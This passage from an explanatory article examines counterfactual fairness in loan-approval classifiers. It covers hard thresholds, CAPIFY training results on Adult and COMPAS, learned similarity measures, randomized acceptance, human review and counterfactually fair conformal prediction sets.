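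An applicant outside the unfair area has a stronger guarantee than one who only passes the counterfactual fairness check. Everyone within 10,000 points of her, male or female, gets the same decision. If everyone in her control and test groups is within that range, CST will find no gap. But being inside the area is not evidence of a group penalty. For example, under the rule with a cut-off of 250,000, a man with a background score of 249,000 is inside it because the bank accepts other men with 251,000.

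### Why a hard threshold always leaves strips

The bank can't remove the strips by changing the threshold if it accepts some people, rejects others, and has applicants at every background score in between. Applicants can then be lined up from someone the bank rejects to someone it accepts, with each less than 10,000 points from the next. Somewhere in the line, a rejected applicant stands next to an accepted one, so both are in the unfair area. The same is true of any yes-or-no rule based on background scores, however complicated.

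If nobody had a background score between 244,000 and 256,000, a threshold of 250,000 would never give two similar people different decisions. Without such a gap, a bank can only reduce the number of people in the strips by putting its threshold where there are few applicants. A regulator could also choose a smaller Δ, but that would change who counts as similar without changing any decision.

### Training a classifier to shrink the area

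Ehyaei and colleagues first tried to train classifiers against the worst case, by finding the similar person for whom the prediction was most wrong and reducing that error. This direct approach can produce non-linear decision boundaries, particularly when there are many features, so they developed a second method, CAPIFY, which favours smoother ones. It minimises

ℓ(v) + μ₁·max ℓ(counterfactuals of v) + μ₂·γ + μ₃·‖∇ℓ‖

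where ℓ is the prediction error for a person whose outcome is known. The second term is the largest error across the versions of that person with different values of the protected attribute, so it discourages flips. The last two terms discourage sudden changes near the person: ‖∇ℓ‖ measures how steeply the error changes, and γ how far it departs from a straight line. In the experiments, all three weights (μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃) were 1.

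The experiments used Adult census data, COMPAS records and four simulated datasets. Gender was the protected attribute in both real datasets, and the researchers fitted their own causal equations to a graph from earlier work. They trained each classifier with 100 random seeds and set Δ to 0.05. The table shows the change from ordinary training to CAPIFY. The last column shows the share of people whose decision could change if their background factors changed slightly but their gender stayed the same.

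| Dataset | Accuracy | In the unfair area | Decision flips with the protected attribute | Decision changes with a small perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80% → 78% | 21% → 7% | 18% → 3% | 4% → 5% |
| COMPAS | 68% → 63% | 21% → 6% | 17% → 1% | 4% → 4% |
| Simulated loans | 85% → 70% | 35% → 22% | 35% → 22% | 23% → 14% |
| Linear simulation | 68% → 62% | 44% → 19% | 43% → 15% | 18% → 9% |
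| Non-linear simulation | 71% → 45% | 57% → 38% | 54% → 36% | 41% → 24% |
| Independent features | 72% → 72% | 5% → 4% | 2% → 0% | 4% → 4% |

On the real datasets, CAPIFY removed most of the flips and left the strips almost unchanged. The results with a smaller radius fit this pattern. When Δ was 0.01 instead of 0.05, the unfair area under CAPIFY fell from 7% to 4% on Adult and from 6% to 2% on COMPAS, close to the share of flips alone.

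Accuracy fell only slightly on the Adult dataset, but on the simulated loans CAPIFY lost 15 percentage points, and 22% of its decisions still depended on gender. On the non-linear simulation, its accuracy was below the 50% that coin tosses would average.

Ordinary adversarial training makes a classifier robust to small changes in recorded features, but it did not make decisions counterfactually fairer. On Adult, 18% of decisions still flipped with gender, the same as under standard training, and on the linear simulation the share of decisions that flipped rose from 43% to 90%.

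The researchers measured flips with the same causal model they used in training, so mistakes in that model would not show up in these figures. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a trained classifier will satisfy CAPI fairness.

### A later method and its costs

The 2025 paper by Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi replaces the search for each person's worst neighbour with a search for the worst shift in the whole population. An imaginary adversary may alter people's records within a fixed average budget, δ. Changing background factors uses up the budget, but switching someone to their counterfactual is free. For linear causal models and several common measures of error, Ehyaei and colleagues prove that the worst case equals

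average of each person's largest counterfactual error + δ × L × steepness

where L limits how fast the error can change with the classifier's output, and steepness is how strongly that output responds to background factors. The formula makes it unnecessary to search for the adversary's best move.

On COMPAS, the new method reduced flips from 22% to 1% and accuracy from 68% to 66%. On a linear simulation, it reduced flips from 38% to 3% and accuracy from 69% to 66%. On Adult, it lost more accuracy for a smaller gain in fairness. Ordinary logistic regression had only 2% flips there, and removing them cut accuracy from 79% to 73%, while the unfair area shrank only from 5% to 4%. The strips on Adult grew slightly, which the researchers attribute to their linear causal model fitting the data poorly.

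### When the causal equations are unknown

A bank cannot calculate anyone's background factors without causal equations, and data alone are not generally enough to determine those equations, as *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) shows. In the paper's example, no experiment could distinguish two models, but a person with the record (1, 0, 0) has the counterfactual (0, 0, 0) under one and (0, 0, N) under the other, where N is a fixed number that could be large. Which people count as similar therefore depends on which model the bank uses.

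Their alternative is to learn the similarity measure by training neural networks on examples that someone has already judged. On the Adult dataset, with the smaller of two similarity limits, networks trained on exact distances correctly classified 95% of pairs as similar or not. Networks trained on labels of "similar" or "not similar" classified 82% correctly, and those trained only on which of two people was closer to a third classified 62% correctly. Classifiers trained with a learned measure had unfair areas close in size to those of CAPIFY, which uses the true equations.

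However, the researchers generated the examples from a causal model they already had. The experiments show that a network can recover a consistent measure of similarity, but they do not show that loan officers or regulators could agree on one.

The 2025 paper proves that training with an estimated measure approaches the best possible result as the data grows, provided the estimate becomes accurate. This is consistent with the 2024 result because the proof relies on information that the data cannot supply, namely the assumptions that background factors enter each equation by addition and that there are no hidden common causes.

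*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) instead assesses similarity in a corrected, fictitious world. People who are equal in that world get equal treatment if the predictor is also accurate for each individual. As with counterfactual fairness, the guarantee covers exact matches.

### Chances that rise gradually

A bank could avoid the jump at the threshold by giving applicants a chance of acceptance that rises gradually with their score. If it kept its original score, the chance could rise steadily from 0% at 215,000 points to 100% at 235,000. If it used background scores instead, the chance could rise from 0% at 240,000 to 100% at 260,000.

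| | Her chance, original score | Her counterfactual's chance, original score | Chance for both, background score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Beth | 0% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Carol | 75% | 100% | 100% |

With the original score, the penalty remains. The differences of 42.5, 100 and 25 percentage points equal the rejection gaps from CST when neighbours' scores were spread evenly within 10,000 points. Because the chances change gradually, the difference between the people around each woman and those around her counterfactual becomes a difference between the woman and her counterfactual.

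Using background scores removes both the jump and the penalty. An applicant 1,000 points below Beth has a chance only 5 percentage points lower than hers. Gradual chances also reduce the reward for gaming the system, since a slightly higher score no longer turns certain rejection into certain acceptance. But Beth, who would definitely get a loan under a hard cut-off of 250,000, now has a 32.5% chance of rejection. The bank would also accept some people with lower scores than people it rejects.

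If the bank draws a new random number for every application, the same person could be rejected one day and accepted the next. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* analyses an earlier method that avoids this by fixing a pseudo-random threshold for each type of record. But that method treats similar people almost as inconsistently as possible, because two near-identical applicants who each have a 50% chance of acceptance will get different decisions about half the time.

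Using one random threshold for everyone usually gives similar people the same decision, but it makes the number of loans unpredictable. If 1,000 applicants had chances of approval spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the bank could accept anywhere from none to all of them with a single draw. With a separate draw for each applicant, it would usually accept between about 475 and 525. The paper proposes a compromise in which similar people usually share a threshold and dissimilar people usually do not. If two people's chances originally differed by no more than the distance between them, the probability that they get different decisions is at most about 1.5 times that distance.

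### Human review of uncertain cases

Reviewing only the people within 10,000 points of the threshold would still miss Ana. The bank could instead review everyone in the unfair area. Under the original rule, these are women who score between 171,500 and 235,000 and men who score between 215,000 and 278,500. This would include all three women and their counterfactuals, but the bank would have to review about three times as many people if applicants are spread evenly.

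Review alone does not remove the penalty. An officer who sees only salary and balance, the same information the bank's formula uses, may make the same decisions. To correct for the penalty, the officer would need an estimate of each applicant's background factors and instructions on how to use it. Even then, the review zone has edges, so the bank would automatically reject a woman who scores 171,000, while one who scores 172,000 would have some chance of persuading the officer.

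Reject-option classification is an automatic alternative, which Benítez-Peña and colleagues list among the methods that adjust a model's output after training. Its usual form favours the disadvantaged group in uncertain cases. If the bank accepted all the women and rejected all the men within 10,000 points of its threshold, women would need a score above 215,000 and men a score above 235,000. This would offset 20,000 points of the penalty and leave 23,500. Beth, with 210,000, would still be refused a loan that her counterfactual would get.

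### Counterfactually fair prediction sets

A model can also express uncertainty by giving a set of possible answers instead of one. For a loan, the set might contain "will repay", "will default" or both. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build sets that contain the true answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. It measures how badly the true answer fitted the model's prediction in past cases and sets a cut-off from those results. For a new applicant, it includes every answer that fits no worse than the cut-off.

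The method can still give a woman and her counterfactual different sets. Guldogan and colleagues prevent this by calculating the misfit for every version of the person and combining the results, for example by averaging them. Suppose a model gives Beth a 45% chance of repaying and her counterfactual a 75% chance, and that the cut-off for misfit is 0.5. The misfit of an answer is 1 minus its probability:

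| Answer | Beth's misfit | Her counterfactual's misfit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Will default | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

When Beth and her counterfactual are judged separately, her set contains only "will default" and her counterfactual's contains only "will repay". With the average, both get "will repay". They are guaranteed to get the same set only if the auditor can recover the background factors exactly from the record.

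Guldogan and colleagues tested this on law school grades, where each set is a range of possible first-year averages. They scored the difference between the ranges for a student and their counterfactual from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average score fell from 0.41 to 0, and the ranges became 9% wider. Merging the separate ranges for the student and counterfactual also made them identical, but 25% wider. In a test that predicted people's occupations from short biographies, the average set grew from 3.3 to 3.5 of the 28 possible occupations.

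The improvement depends on accurate counterfactuals. When the researchers added random errors to the counterfactuals, the difference between the sets rose to only 0.03 on the law school data, but to 0.11 on the biographies, where ordinary conformal prediction produced a difference of 0.20.

A borderline applicant benefits mainly because the bank can see when the evidence supports both answers and ask for more information. The method removes the group penalty from the sets but not from the original model's probabilities, so the penalty returns if the bank breaks ties by choosing the answer with the higher probability. Two almost identical people can also get different sets if their misfits fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, although moving from "will repay" to "either" is less drastic than moving from acceptance to rejection.

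The 90% guarantee is also an average over all applicants, so errors could be more common among borderline ones. Guldogan and colleagues cite experiments in which prediction sets improved human decisions, and others suggesting that making the sets equally reliable for every group can increase the disparity in the decisions people make with them.
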